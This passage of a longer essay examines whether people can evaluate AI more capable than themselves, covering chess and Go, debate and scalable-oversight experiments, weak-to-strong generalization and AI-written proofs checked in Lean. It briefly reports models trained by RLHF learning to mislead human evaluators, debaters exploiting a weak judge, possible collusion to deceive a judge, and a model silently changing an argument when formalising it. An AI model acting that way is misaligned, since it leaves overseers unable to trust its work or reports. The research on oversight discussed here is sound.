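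Those reviewers are also the weak point of the reply. Legislators have staff economists and the FDA has its own scientists, so the institutions close the gap between the public and the experts partly by hiring other experts. If a machine were ahead of every expert, the institutions would have to rely on results or on other machines, which may share its mistakes. They can still learn a lot from results. A trial can show that a drug works when nobody knows why, and a regulator can require a new way of running the power grid to succeed in one town before others adopt it.

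A machine modestly ahead of the best experts would therefore usually fall on the bounded side. The experts could question it, check much of its work and compare its results with its promises. But Rost's distinction depends on what the overseers can do, and only indirectly on the size of the gap. If they could barely evaluate human advice on some question, a small further gap might leave them unable to evaluate the machine's. The public could still see each year whether inflation was on target if a machine set interest rates slightly better than any economist. But if it advised a government to release a new engineered organism into the wild, there might be no comparable results until after the release.

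## What happens when weaker players and judges face stronger ones

Rost's account of oversight leaves open how far ahead a machine could be before people could no longer hold it accountable. Chess and Go allow a more exact version of the question, because standard ratings measure the gap in skill between two players, and machines have been better than every human player for years. Researchers have also had weaker judges assess stronger AI systems and counted how often the judges were right.

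### What a lead in chess means

An Elo rating, which takes its name from the physicist Arpad Elo, is a number for playing strength. If one player's rating is D points higher than another's, her expected score in a game between them is

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A player who leads by 100 rating points has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−100/400)), or about 64 per cent. The expected score rises to 76 per cent with a lead of 200 points and 91 per cent with a lead of 400. Leaving draws aside, every 400 points multiplies the odds by ten, so the stronger player is a 10 to 1 favourite with a lead of 400 and a 100 to 1 favourite with a lead of 800. A slightly better player might be 50 points ahead, which gives an expected score of 57 per cent.

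The formula can also convert a match result into a rating gap. Gobet and Sala (2019), in *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*, recall that in 2017 the program AlphaGo Master beat Ke Jie, then the world's top Go player, by three games to none. A few months later its successor, AlphaGo Zero, beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11, which corresponds to a lead of about 360 points. The formula gives no usable figure for Ke Jie's loss, because it puts a player who scores nothing infinitely far behind. Once a machine wins every game against people, those games no longer show how large its lead is.

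### Losing a game and following it

A chess rating predicts who will win, but a player can lose a game and still understand it. To win, she has to find good moves herself, one after another, with the clock running. A player who finds the right move 39 times in 40 may understand almost the whole game and still lose because of the one she missed. Afterwards she can go back to that point and spend an evening working out why her opponent's play was good. Coaches rely on this when they explain games to pupils who would lose to them nearly every time.

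In the second game of Garry Kasparov's 1997 match with Deep Blue, the machine built up a positional advantage and gave him no chance to counter-attack. According to Gobet and Sala, this astonished other grandmasters as well as Kasparov, who was so surprised that he accused the programmers of cheating, a charge he maintained for nearly 20 years. The grandmasters were astonished because they understood the play well enough to see how good it was. A beginner would probably have noticed nothing unusual.

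Ke Jie said after his defeat that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". He was talking about how little people had discovered in thousands of years, which leaves open whether they could learn the rest from a machine.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, taught itself chess from the rules alone and became far better than any human. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could detect many familiar human concepts in the activity inside its neural network, even though learning without human games might have given it ideas that had nothing in common with ours.

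Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked instead for ideas that AlphaZero had and people lacked. They started with positions where two versions of the program, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move. By the formula, the stronger version should score about 61 per cent against the weaker one, so these were ideas it had picked up late in its training. They then worked in three steps:

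1. AlphaZero's network turns each position into thousands of numbers. The researchers compared the line of play it preferred with lines it rejected, and looked for a weighted sum of a few of those numbers that separated the two. They treated each such sum as a possible concept.
2. They gave examples of the concept to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero and checked whether it then chose better moves in new positions. This step removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.
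3. Of those left, they dropped another 27.1 per cent because the games of human grandmasters seemed to contain the idea already.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then each tried to solve a set of puzzles. The puzzles were positions where one of the concepts pointed to the best move. Next they studied AlphaZero's solutions, which came with no explanation in words. Finally they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it agreed with AlphaZero's.

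| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they improved from 25 per cent to 47 per cent. In one of the puzzles, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero moved it further along the same diagonal, waited for Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The detour weakened the defences around Black's king by drawing the pawn forward, though it looks like a waste of time. Several moves later AlphaZero gave up its queen for a knight and a bishop, a sacrifice that would have lost the game if the pawn had not moved.

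A club player can follow that plan once somebody points it out, although one of the best players in the world missed it. This counts against the strong reading of the argument's fourth premise, that a mind cannot assess reasoning it could not have produced. The grandmasters' higher scores on new puzzles also suggest some understanding, because they could use the ideas elsewhere. The scores are weaker evidence that the grandmasters could explain the ideas, and Schut and colleagues admit that their descriptions may not fully capture the concepts.

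The experiment had only four participants and no comparison group. The grandmasters did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two. They may also have learned simply to look for strange moves, though top players do that anyway. And because the researchers kept only concepts that a weaker program could learn, their results don't show how much of AlphaZero's chess people could learn. (The 97.6 per cent doesn't show this either, since many of the discarded candidates were probably familiar ideas or quirks of a single position.)

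### What Go players learned

The evidence from Go covers many more people. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Shin, Kim and colleagues examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo, a program stronger than any human, to estimate how far each move fell short of the best one. If the best move gave a 60 per cent chance of winning and the player's move gave 57 per cent, the player's move scored 97 out of 100.

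The quality of play changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017, when AlphaGo beat the former world champion Lee Sedol and other superhuman programs appeared. To test whether players had only memorised the machines' moves, Shin and colleagues looked at moves where memory would help little. They still found improvement after excluding the moves that matched KataGo's choice, about 40 per cent of the total. Moves 21 to 50 had also improved, though by then nearly every game has reached a position the players have never seen. Players also replied better just after an opponent had departed from the line KataGo recommended.

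They also became better at experimenting. Before the programs arrived, a move that departed from every earlier game was about 0.6 points worse than other moves, adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. After the programs arrived, the difference was about 0.1 points.

A comparison of play before and after 2016 cannot rule out other causes, such as better training. *Computers and chess masters* describes a study that comes closer to doing so. Go players serving in the Korean army, who had no access to the new programs, did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. The paper also describes research in which the improvement levelled off at about two percentage points in less than two years, with younger players gaining considerably more than older ones. So people learned from the machines but did not catch up with them.

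Some of what people knew about go survived the arrival of superhuman AI. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, studied more than 118,000 games played between people since 1600 and found that AI had only modestly and briefly disrupted the choice of opening moves. He suggests that human and machine play were converging. If so, much of what people had worked out over the centuries was sound, and the machines' ideas added to a game that players already largely understood, which would help explain why players could learn those ideas.

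### Judges who cannot see the evidence

A Go player can test a machine's idea by playing it, but someone judging a machine's answer to a question often has only the machine's arguments to go on, and those may support the wrong answer. Most experiments on this problem use debate between two AI systems. Some researchers make the judge weaker than the debaters by hiding information from the judge, and others by choosing a less able judge. Hiding information doesn't test the claim about smarter machines, because a judge who hasn't seen a document may still be able to understand it.

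The best-known result comes from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). The experiment used questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read but the judge could not. Each question had one right answer and one tempting wrong one. The debaters argued for three rounds and could quote from the story, and a program marked the genuine quotations. In a comparison setup called consultancy, other judges questioned a single AI adviser, which was assigned to argue for the right answer half the time and the wrong one the other half.

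| Judges | No help | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

People who saw only a debate did nearly as well as people who had read the stories, who scored 89 per cent on a similar set of questions in earlier research. AI judges became more accurate when Khan and colleagues made the debaters more persuasive, but less accurate when they made the single adviser more persuasive. A likely reason is that an adviser can leave out a passage that weakens its case, while an opponent in a debate can quote it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that human judges in an earlier experiment made many of their mistakes because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence.

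The judges in this experiment were, as Khan and colleagues put it, "otherwise as capable" as the debaters. Most of the human judges could presumably have read a story in under half an hour and answered the question themselves. The result shows that debate is a good way for a judge to get facts from two parties who know more than she does. It provides very little evidence about whether she can assess reasoning that would be too hard for her even if she had the whole text.

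### Judges with less ability

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) separated the two kinds of weakness. They had AI models judge debates on 128 questions from each of nine sets. In three of the sets, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic and graduate-level science, everyone had the same information, and the judge was often a weaker model than the debaters.

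Debate made the judge more accurate than it was alone when it lacked the article, but helped little or not at all when it lacked only ability. Debate also beat a single adviser on every set, but that is an easy test because the adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time.

In a more telling comparison, the adviser chose which answer to defend. When it argued alone, the judges were just as easily convinced by a wrong choice as by a right one. With an opponent, they were much better at rejecting a wrong choice and only a little worse at accepting a right one. In these experiments, debate seems to have protected weak judges from bad advice more than it helped them perform above their own level. Kenton and colleagues suggest the gains may also have been small because developers train models to answer questions, not to judge debates.

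People might be better than models at judging debates. An early hint came from *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), in which people could chat with an unreliable language model while working on difficult tasks. People who had the model's help did substantially better than either the model or people alone. They must have used some of its help without believing all of it.

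In October 2026, Carro, Mester and colleagues published *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, a larger experiment with human judges and no hidden document. They recruited 507 non-experts to judge statements about ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or took part in one of the other procedures, and then chose again. The researchers arranged the groups so that about half the people began with a false belief.

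Debate raised the share of correct choices from 41 to 58 per cent. A single adviser left it almost unchanged, at 51 per cent before and 49 after. Carro and colleagues also tested AI models as judges, here without giving them any beliefs beforehand:

| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% |
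| Gemma 3 (4 billion parameters) | 72% | 48% |

Claude Sonnet 4's fall could be due to chance, but the fall for Gemma, a very small model, is too large to be. Gemma ended up doing about as well as guessing, so the debates seem to have confused it.

The human result is encouraging but weaker than it looks. If the debates had only confused everyone into guessing, the score would still have risen from 41 to 50 per cent. With about a hundred people in each part of the experiment, chance could move a score by ten points either way, so 58 per cent is not clearly better than guessing. The people who had a single adviser also started ten points higher, so they had less room to improve.

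Pooling judgements helped somewhat. When small groups voted after reading a debate, with confident members' votes counting for more, their score rose from 46 to 65 per cent, and talking it over afterwards didn't raise it further. Confidence was also a useful signal. People who rated theirs at 75 or more out of 100 after a debate were right 74 per cent of the time.

Carro and colleagues' experiment comes closer to testing the claim than Khan and colleagues' did, because it relies on a real difference between the judges and the debaters. But much of that difference was in knowledge. Someone who believes that supersonic airliners never flew can correct the mistake by learning a fact, without becoming any smarter. A stricter test would give people an argument that was hard to reason through even though they knew every fact in it, and see whether a debate, a teacher or more time helped them to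 judge it. None of these experiments with human judges did that.

Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Elasky and colleagues, who found that when no information is hidden, debate between models helps only if the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. That limits today's uses of debate, but people would face the same gap in ability with a smarter machine.

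### Training a machine on a weaker judge's verdicts

Judges' mistakes matter more when developers train models on the judges' verdicts. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a developer adjusts a model to produce more of what people approve of. If people approve of some wrong answers, the model can learn to produce those too.

Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models in this way to answer questions and write programs. People then made more mistakes when evaluating the models' work. The researchers next rewarded a model only when its work was correct, which for a program meant passing every test. Its work became more accurate, but people's approval rose only slightly or fell. Its explanations were often unconvincing because it had not been rewarded for persuading people, and evaluators tended to mark its answers as "unsure".

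So approval and accuracy can each rise without the other. The trouble in this experiment comes from what the training rewards, so it doesn't measure how well people judge a more able machine. But it is a warning that a machine no better than people at a task can still become very good at persuading them that it has done the task well.

Debate may reduce the problem but doesn't remove it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a method in which a weak judge sees a problem, a stronger model's answer and a critic's argument, and the judge's verdict serves as the reward. Carro and colleagues mention two other studies from 2026. In one, training debaters with a weaker AI judge made answers to mathematical problems more accurate, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. In the other, models trained through debate were less likely to exploit flaws in their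 reward than models trained on ordinary AI feedback.

A different hope is that a strong model might learn the right lesson from a poor teacher. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained strong models on answers from weaker ones and found that the strong models usually did better than the weaker ones. To see how, suppose a teacher gives a bright pupil 1,000 worked additions, 100 of which contain random slips. A pupil who looks for a rule will find that ordinary addition fits the other 900 and can ignore the slips. But if the teacher always forgets to carry the one, the mistakes follow a rule too, and the pupil may learn it.

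*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) finds that, under certain assumptions, the pupil can beat the teacher by at least as much as the two disagree. The main limits are the teacher's quality and the training goal, and a pupil that trains too long on poor answers starts to copy their mistakes.

These experiments vary ability, but they don't test whether a weak judge can evaluate strong reasoning, because the weak model is never given the strong model's work. If the method succeeded with people as the teachers, they might get a machine that was usually right on questions they couldn't answer themselves, but they would still need a way to find out that it was right. In these experiments, researchers can measure the strong model's success only because they already have the correct answers.

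### From a capability gap to a chance of success

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to calculate how likely a weaker system is to oversee a stronger one successfully. They did not assume that a system's skill at a particular task is the same as its general ability. Instead, they described the relation with a line that is flat, then rises, then goes flat again:

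- skill = E₁, if general ability g is below g₁
- skill = E₁ + α(g − g₁), if g is between g₁ and g₂
- skill = E₂, if g is above g₂

Below g₁, a system is too weak for the task, and a little more ability makes no difference. A toddler who learns a few more words still loses every game of chess. Between g₁ and g₂, extra ability improves performance at a rate set by α. Above g₂, more ability no longer helps, as with two perfect players of noughts and crosses, who always draw.

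To test this pattern, Engels and colleagues asked language models to write programs for a counting game. Two players take turns adding between one and four to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The winning method is to leave the total at 1, 6, 11 or 16. The models' results broadly followed the curve and stopped improving once a model had discovered the method.

The curve is useful for thinking about judging. Someone checking a finished sudoku is on the upper flat part, where she makes no mistakes and a cleverer solver gains no advantage over her. Gemma may have been on the lower flat part when it tried to judge Carro and colleagues' debates. Between the two, the effect of a lead in general ability depends heavily on α. If α is 1, a 50-point lead in general ability becomes a 50-point lead at the task, with an expected score of 57 per cent. If α is 3, it becomes a 150-point lead,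 with an expected score of 70 per cent. This is a version of the argument's third premise, that a small step in intelligence can make a large difference, but here researchers can measure the difference for each task.

For debate, they counted how often each judge was right with each model as the debater. From these counts they calculated two Elo ratings for each model, one as a judge and one as a debater. They compared both with the model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. To find the chance of success for a given gap in general ability, they read the two task ratings off the fitted lines and put the difference into the Elo formula.

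Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge as able as the debaters has a 200-point advantage over them at this task and so is right 76 per cent of the time. If judging skill falls by half a point for each point of general ability lost, a judge 400 points weaker than the debaters loses the whole advantage and is right only 50 per cent of the time.

The main debate results come from the TruthfulQA question set, where the debaters have no hidden document, so the experiment does vary ability. The judges' ratings rose with their general ability, but the debaters' ratings stayed flat. More able debaters were no better at defeating the judge, presumably because one of the two always argued for the truth and had also improved. Judges also improved with ability on two other question sets, but hardly at all on a fourth.

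The calculation also allows for several stages, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next, and so on. Each stage has a smaller gap and so a better chance of success, but every stage has to succeed. If four stages each work 90 per cent of the time, all four work only 66 per cent of the time. Engels and colleagues estimate that, with the best number of stages, debate succeeds 51.7 per cent of the time at a gap of 400 points, barely more than the 50 per cent a judge would get by picking sides at random.

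That is a poor result for debate, but 400 points is a large gap. People would prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times as often as the weaker one's. On the rising part of the curve, a judge who falls behind gets worse gradually, which fits the weak version of the claim, that evaluation becomes less reliable as the gap grows. The strong version, that evaluation becomes impossible, would hold only if people were on the lower flat part for the reasoning in question and stayed there whatever help they had.

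The estimate relies heavily on extrapolation. It assumes that the rising lines continue without going flat, although the flat parts are what make the model plausible. It multiplies the stages together as if a mistake at one had no effect on the next. It also assumes that the debaters really oppose each other, while two advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge. All the judges were AI models, which may be a poor guide to how people judge. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, people judged the debates more accurately than any of the models.

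## How much of today's machine reasoning people can follow

Researchers usually test weak judges on short questions with a time limit. In September 2026, mathematicians faced a much harder test with no time limit, a long proof about the motion of fluids that an AI system had written. The leading experts on the subject could study every page.

### The Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids. Engineers use them to design aircraft, and forecasters use them to predict the weather. The equations treat a fluid as continuous rather than made of molecules, so they might allow some tiny part of it to reach an infinite speed, which no real fluid can do. Viscosity, the internal friction that makes honey flow slowly, counteracts this by smoothing out the motion. For about 90 years nobody knew whether viscosity always prevents infinite speeds. In 2000 the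 Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a million-dollar prize.

Under the institute's rules, proving any one of four statements settles the question. In statements A and B, a fluid that starts out moving smoothly, with nothing pushing it, stays smooth forever. In statements C and D, the motion can break down when an outside force pushes the fluid. That force has to be smooth, meaning that neither it nor any of its rates of change ever jumps or becomes infinite. Without this requirement, an infinitely strong force could be used to make the fluid infinitely fast.

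OpenAI's announcement, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), came on 8 September and covered statements C and D. In the solution, a smooth force acts on a fluid that starts at rest. A vortex forms and spirals inwards, getting thinner and faster until its speed grows without bound, though its energy stays finite. The proof doesn't show whether a fluid could do this without the force, and *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* (2026) notes that it doesn't address the versions of the problem that have no force. According to Scientific American, most experts leave the force out when they state the problem because they assumed it wouldn't affect the answer.

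About 10,000 AI agents, running on an unreleased model, found the proof in 88 hours. OpenAI published it as a 166-page manuscript in English, *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes*, and as a formal proof in the programming language Lean. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, wrote and verified the Lean version in 17 hours.

### What a Lean check guarantees

In Lean, every step of a proof must follow by a fixed rule from axioms, definitions or earlier steps, and a small program called the kernel checks that it does. Authors can use the word "sorry" to make Lean accept a claim without proof, but anyone can search a finished proof for that word and for extra axioms. If the proof contains neither, and the kernel has no bugs, the theorem follows from the standard axioms of mathematics.

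Lean cannot check whether the theorem is the one people wanted, so, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* points out, people still have to check that the statement in Lean is equivalent to the original problem. Suppose a mathematician wants to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but her definition of "prime" accidentally includes every odd number. Lean will accept a very short proof, since every even number above 2 is 1 plus an odd number, but the result is worthless. Checking the statement usually takes far less work than checking the proof, because a statement may fill half a page and its proof hundreds.

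Lean is therefore an excellent way to check an answer. Two weeks after the announcement, Javier Gómez-Serrano, a Brown University mathematician who uses AI in his research, said in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that OpenAI's code compiled as expected and that his colleagues seemed to agree the result was correct. At about the same time, the mathematical physicist Gregory Eyink said in Science News' *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy* that he didn't think anyone had completely verified the proof "on the human side". So mathematicians had strong grounds for accepting the result before any of them had been through the whole argument.

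### Why the Lean proof does not vouch for the manuscript

*Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) showed that Lean's check did not cover the steps of the manuscript.

They start with a small example, the theorem that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. Their deliberately wrong proof claims that the expression equals (x − 1)(x + 1)², and that neither factor is negative in that range. Both claims are false. When x is 0, the expression equals 1 but the product equals −1. They asked ChatGPT to write this argument in Lean. It returned a proof that Lean accepted, but it had switched to the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without saying so. Lean was right to accept the proof, because the theorem is true. But a user who saw only that the code compiled might conclude that her own argument was sound.

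Bastounis and colleagues found subtler mismatches between the manuscript and the Lean version of the Navier–Stokes proof. One is in a lemma, a minor result used to prove the main one, about how smooth a function must be for a certain operation to turn it into a second function of a given smoothness. To control m derivatives (rates of change, rates of change of those, and so on) of the second function, the manuscript needs m + 4 derivatives of the first, while the Lean version needs m + 5, so Lean has checked a weaker lemma. The main theorem evidently doesn't depend on the stronger lemma, since Lean accepted the theorem without it. At another point, where the manuscript limits the effect of pressure, the Lean proof reaches a different limit by a substantially different argument.

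The way models produce Lean code encourages such changes. A model revises its code until Lean accepts it. If a step in the manuscript is wrong, Lean will reject a faithful translation, so the model can succeed only by replacing the step. It may also replace a correct step with one that is easier to write in Lean.

Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the manuscript is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Anders Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, but not the one in the paper. OpenAI says its models may have come up with two distinct proofs.

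Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program could translate every mathematical text faithfully, because resolving the ambiguities in ordinary language is harder than telling whether any given program will stop. This claim concerns the worst cases, and comparing two versions of one lemma can be easy. When the researchers directed ChatGPT to both passages, it described the mismatch in a little over three minutes, while tracing the differences through the code took them much longer.

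The mismatches matter most to people trying to follow the manuscript. A reader who gets stuck on a lemma can't tell from the successful Lean check whether the lemma is too hard for her or wrong. To be sure of the written steps, mathematicians must check them by hand or formalise the manuscript's argument.

### Answers, solutions and digestion

Mathematicians who tried to read the manuscript in September were frustrated. James Maynard of Oxford told NPR that it had been very difficult "to really extract any human understanding" from the proof. Gómez-Serrano said that it was "not written for humans" and did not explain which parts were important and which were routine. He thought it could help the field after serious rewriting. The manuscript includes a physical description of the vortex and an outline of about 18 pages, but these evidently weren't enough to help readers understand the proof.

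The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue that OpenAI has produced an answer but perhaps not yet a solution. In what they call the logical sense, a proof is a chain of valid deductions that a mechanical procedure could check, as the Lean code is. In the intelligible sense, a proof gives mathematicians ideas that they can grasp, explain to one another and use to make further progress. People used to have to grasp some of the ideas behind an enormously complicated logical proof before they could produce it, but a machine can now supply a logical proof that is not intelligible in this sense.

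De Toffoli and Duede think that the opposite failure, insight without a complete proof, is at least as serious. William Thurston had a major insight behind his famous theorem about three-dimensional spaces, but his proofs were incomplete, and critics worried that this would block progress rather than inspire it. De Toffoli and Duede therefore want a proof to be both logical and intelligible. This is a fair standard, but a machine could supply the logical proof and people could make it intelligible later.

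The mathematician Terence Tao calls this later work proof digestion. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) describes five stages: someone finds a proof, someone verifies it, someone explains it clearly, other mathematicians absorb and accept it, and it enters the textbooks, often in a very different form. Tao predicted that AI would speed up the early stages much more than the later ones, and that the resulting pile of proofs would cause "proof indigestion". He also warned that mathematicians might soon have a verified proof of a major result that no human understood well enough to explain. OpenAI announced its proof three weeks after the date on the essay.

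Tao finds that AI systems often dwell on trivial points and hurry past the most original ones. He also thinks their writing can be too smooth, making the hard steps of a proof look as easy as the routine ones. A human author who struggled with a step usually leaves traces, such as an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark, that help readers see where to slow down.

He suggests that authors should not publish a result unless they could give a clear, expert-level talk about it. In his view, a proof that no human can properly explain is incomplete, even if a computer has verified it. This is a rule about when mathematicians should consider their work finished, and it doesn't imply that there are proofs no human could ever explain.

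### People who have explained the proof

Zhen Lei and Xiao Ren, mathematicians at Fudan University in Shanghai, have since rewritten the whole argument for human readers. They published the first half as *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* before the end of September 2026, and the second as *Part II* in November. They call their account "readable and accessible" and claim no original mathematics.

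They describe a vortex whose core shrinks as it speeds up. When 99 per cent of the time left before the breakdown has passed, the core is about a tenth as wide, a tenth as long and ten times as fast. Its volume has fallen to about a thousandth and its energy per unit of volume has risen about a hundredfold, so it has about a tenth of its former energy. The same changes happen each time another 99 per cent of the remaining time passes, so the speed can grow without limit while the energy stays finite.

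Such a vortex does not quite obey the equations. The flow in a ring around the core lacks some of the momentum that the equations require, and the shortfall grows without limit as the vortex collapses. An outside force could make up the difference, but it would have to become infinite, which the rules forbid. The proof instead adds rapid ripples, which Lei and Ren call pulses, to the flow. A ripple's velocity averages to zero because it points one way as much as the other, but the momentum it carries depends on the square of its velocity, which has a nonzero average. (The average of a cosine wave is 0, but the average of its square is 1/2.) Ripples of the right size and direction therefore carry the missing momentum.

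The vortex stretches the ripples, which limits the directions in which they can carry momentum. The vortex must therefore have a shape whose shortfall lies within those limits. The ripples also leave smaller errors, which the proof corrects in repeated rounds until the remaining outside force is smooth right up to the breakdown.

Lei and Ren changed some of the details. Their first part includes a new, simpler model of how the core works, and their second part leaves out some intermediate calculations in each round of corrections. They probably could not have done this without understanding much of the proof.

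Other mathematicians have used the result, but using a result doesn't always show that someone understands it. In *Density of Forces Producing Navier–Stokes Blowup*, Cao, Chi and Nie (2026) shrank OpenAI's vortex and placed it in a still pocket inside another flow, where the two could not affect each other. This let them produce a breakdown near any smooth flow, and they mainly needed to know what the theorem says to do it.

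Another group studied the vortex itself. In *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations* (2026), Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol identified general features of OpenAI's vortex and proved that a flow with those features cannot break down if the force is analytic. An analytic force is smooth, and its values in any small region determine its values everywhere. A force of zero is analytic, so a vortex with these features presumably could not settle the versions of the problem without a force. Their result is a new conclusion from the machine's idea, and someone who had only confirmed the steps would probably not have reached it.

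Mathematicians have also understood earlier machine results. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes how an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can occur between points in the plane. A group including Noga Alon and Tim Gowers then checked the proof, simplified it, and put it in context.

In July, Tao published *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) on his blog, What's new. The Jacobian conjecture is that if a certain kind of formula can be undone near every point, it can be undone everywhere. AI found a formula for which this is false. A computer can easily check such a counterexample by confirming that the formula meets the condition and sends two different points to the same place. The check doesn't show why the formula works or how anyone might have thought of it, so that was left for someone like Tao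 to explain.

### Proofs of a million lines

On 26 October OpenAI announced three more results. One was a proof of the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little room a needle needs to point in every direction. Mathematicians had proved it in up to three dimensions, and OpenAI said its model had proved it in any number of dimensions. Another was a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which sets a limit on how fast any method can solve certain hard problems. OpenAI released the model's output for these two results so that experts could start to study it.

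The third concerned Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe every fundamental force except gravity. Another of the Millennium Prize Problems is to prove that the theory is mathematically sound and predicts no massless particles. OpenAI's model produced a claimed proof of the first part. The company gave the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists and did not publish it.

Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the committee said it was satisfied on 10 November. Its members had checked that the statement in Lean matched the problem, and they published the Lean code, which is about a million lines long. They did not release the written proof, which they "do not claim to fully understand". The physicists had endorsed the answer without claiming to follow all of the reasoning, and outsiders could not test whether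 anything besides its length made it hard to follow.

Ten days later, Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about the pattern of the prime numbers, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, with no prose version. Within a day or so, independent mathematicians had run it through several different proof-checkers, so it could be wrong only if every checker had a bug that let it through.

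Someone who read one line every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would need about a year for the Yang–Mills code and 16 years for the Riemann code. These figures overstate how much there is to understand, because Lean requires authors to spell out things that a mathematician would skip. The Yang–Mills code has almost 900 lines for every page of the written proof. But for the Riemann Hypothesis, mathematicians have to work out the ideas from the code alone.

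### Exposition, length or ideas

People might find these proofs hard because they are badly written, because they are very long, or because they contain ideas that humans cannot grasp. Only the last reason would support the strong version of the claim about smarter machines.

If bad writing is the problem, a rewrite should fix it without changing the main ideas. This is largely what happened with the Navier–Stokes proof. On 22 September Gómez-Serrano thought the proof didn't teach people much, and by the end of the month Lei and Ren had explained half of it. Their two parts come to more than 280 pages, over a hundred more than the manuscript, so the manuscript's length can't have been the main obstacle. The manuscript was apparently too compressed where readers needed help.

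The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had a similar experience with simpler results about frictionless fluids, which he and Alpöge obtained with the help of AI. According to Quanta Magazine, he called the first machine-written proof Alpöge sent him the most horrendous he had ever read, and apologised for publishing a paper that was "AI slop". The method behind the results came largely from the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

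If length is the problem, experts should be able to master any part they choose, but putting the parts together will take many people a long time. The little that outsiders know about the Yang–Mills proof, which builds on techniques Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, fits this explanation. The physicist Edward Witten told Mint that Balaban's programme had no obvious obstacles but was very complicated, and that ten people like Balaban might have finished it by the 1990s. If he is right, people hadn't finished the proof because too few of them worked on it, not because it needed a concept that only a machine could have.

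If a proof contained an idea that humans could not grasp, some passage, perhaps quite a short one, would stay obscure however well people or machines taught it. Machines would still use the idea successfully in new problems, which would show that it was a real idea rather than a lucky calculation. Nobody seems to have reported such a passage.

The Riemann proof might contain reasoning that people cannot follow, since nobody has yet had time to explain it. Months before Alpöge's proof appeared, Alessandro Maria Masullo had shown other mathematicians a 900-page draft of his own, written without AI. They were still checking it when Alpöge's came out. If Masullo's proof is correct, a person can prove the Riemann Hypothesis, but the machine may have done so by a route that people find much harder.

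Researchers could test whether a machine's proof is hard to follow because of bad writing, length, or the limits of human capacity. They could choose passages from the proof at random and give one group of mathematicians the original, another a careful rewrite, and a third the rewrite with a teacher and several months to study it. Everyone would then try new problems that needed the same ideas, as the grandmasters did after studying AlphaZero's chess. A large gain from the rewrite would suggest that bad writing was the obstacle, and steady progress with time would suggest that length was. If every group scored near zero on certain passages while machines could still solve the problems, limited human capacity would become a serious possibility. The random choice matters because mathematicians would otherwise tend to publish explanations of the parts they had managed to explain.

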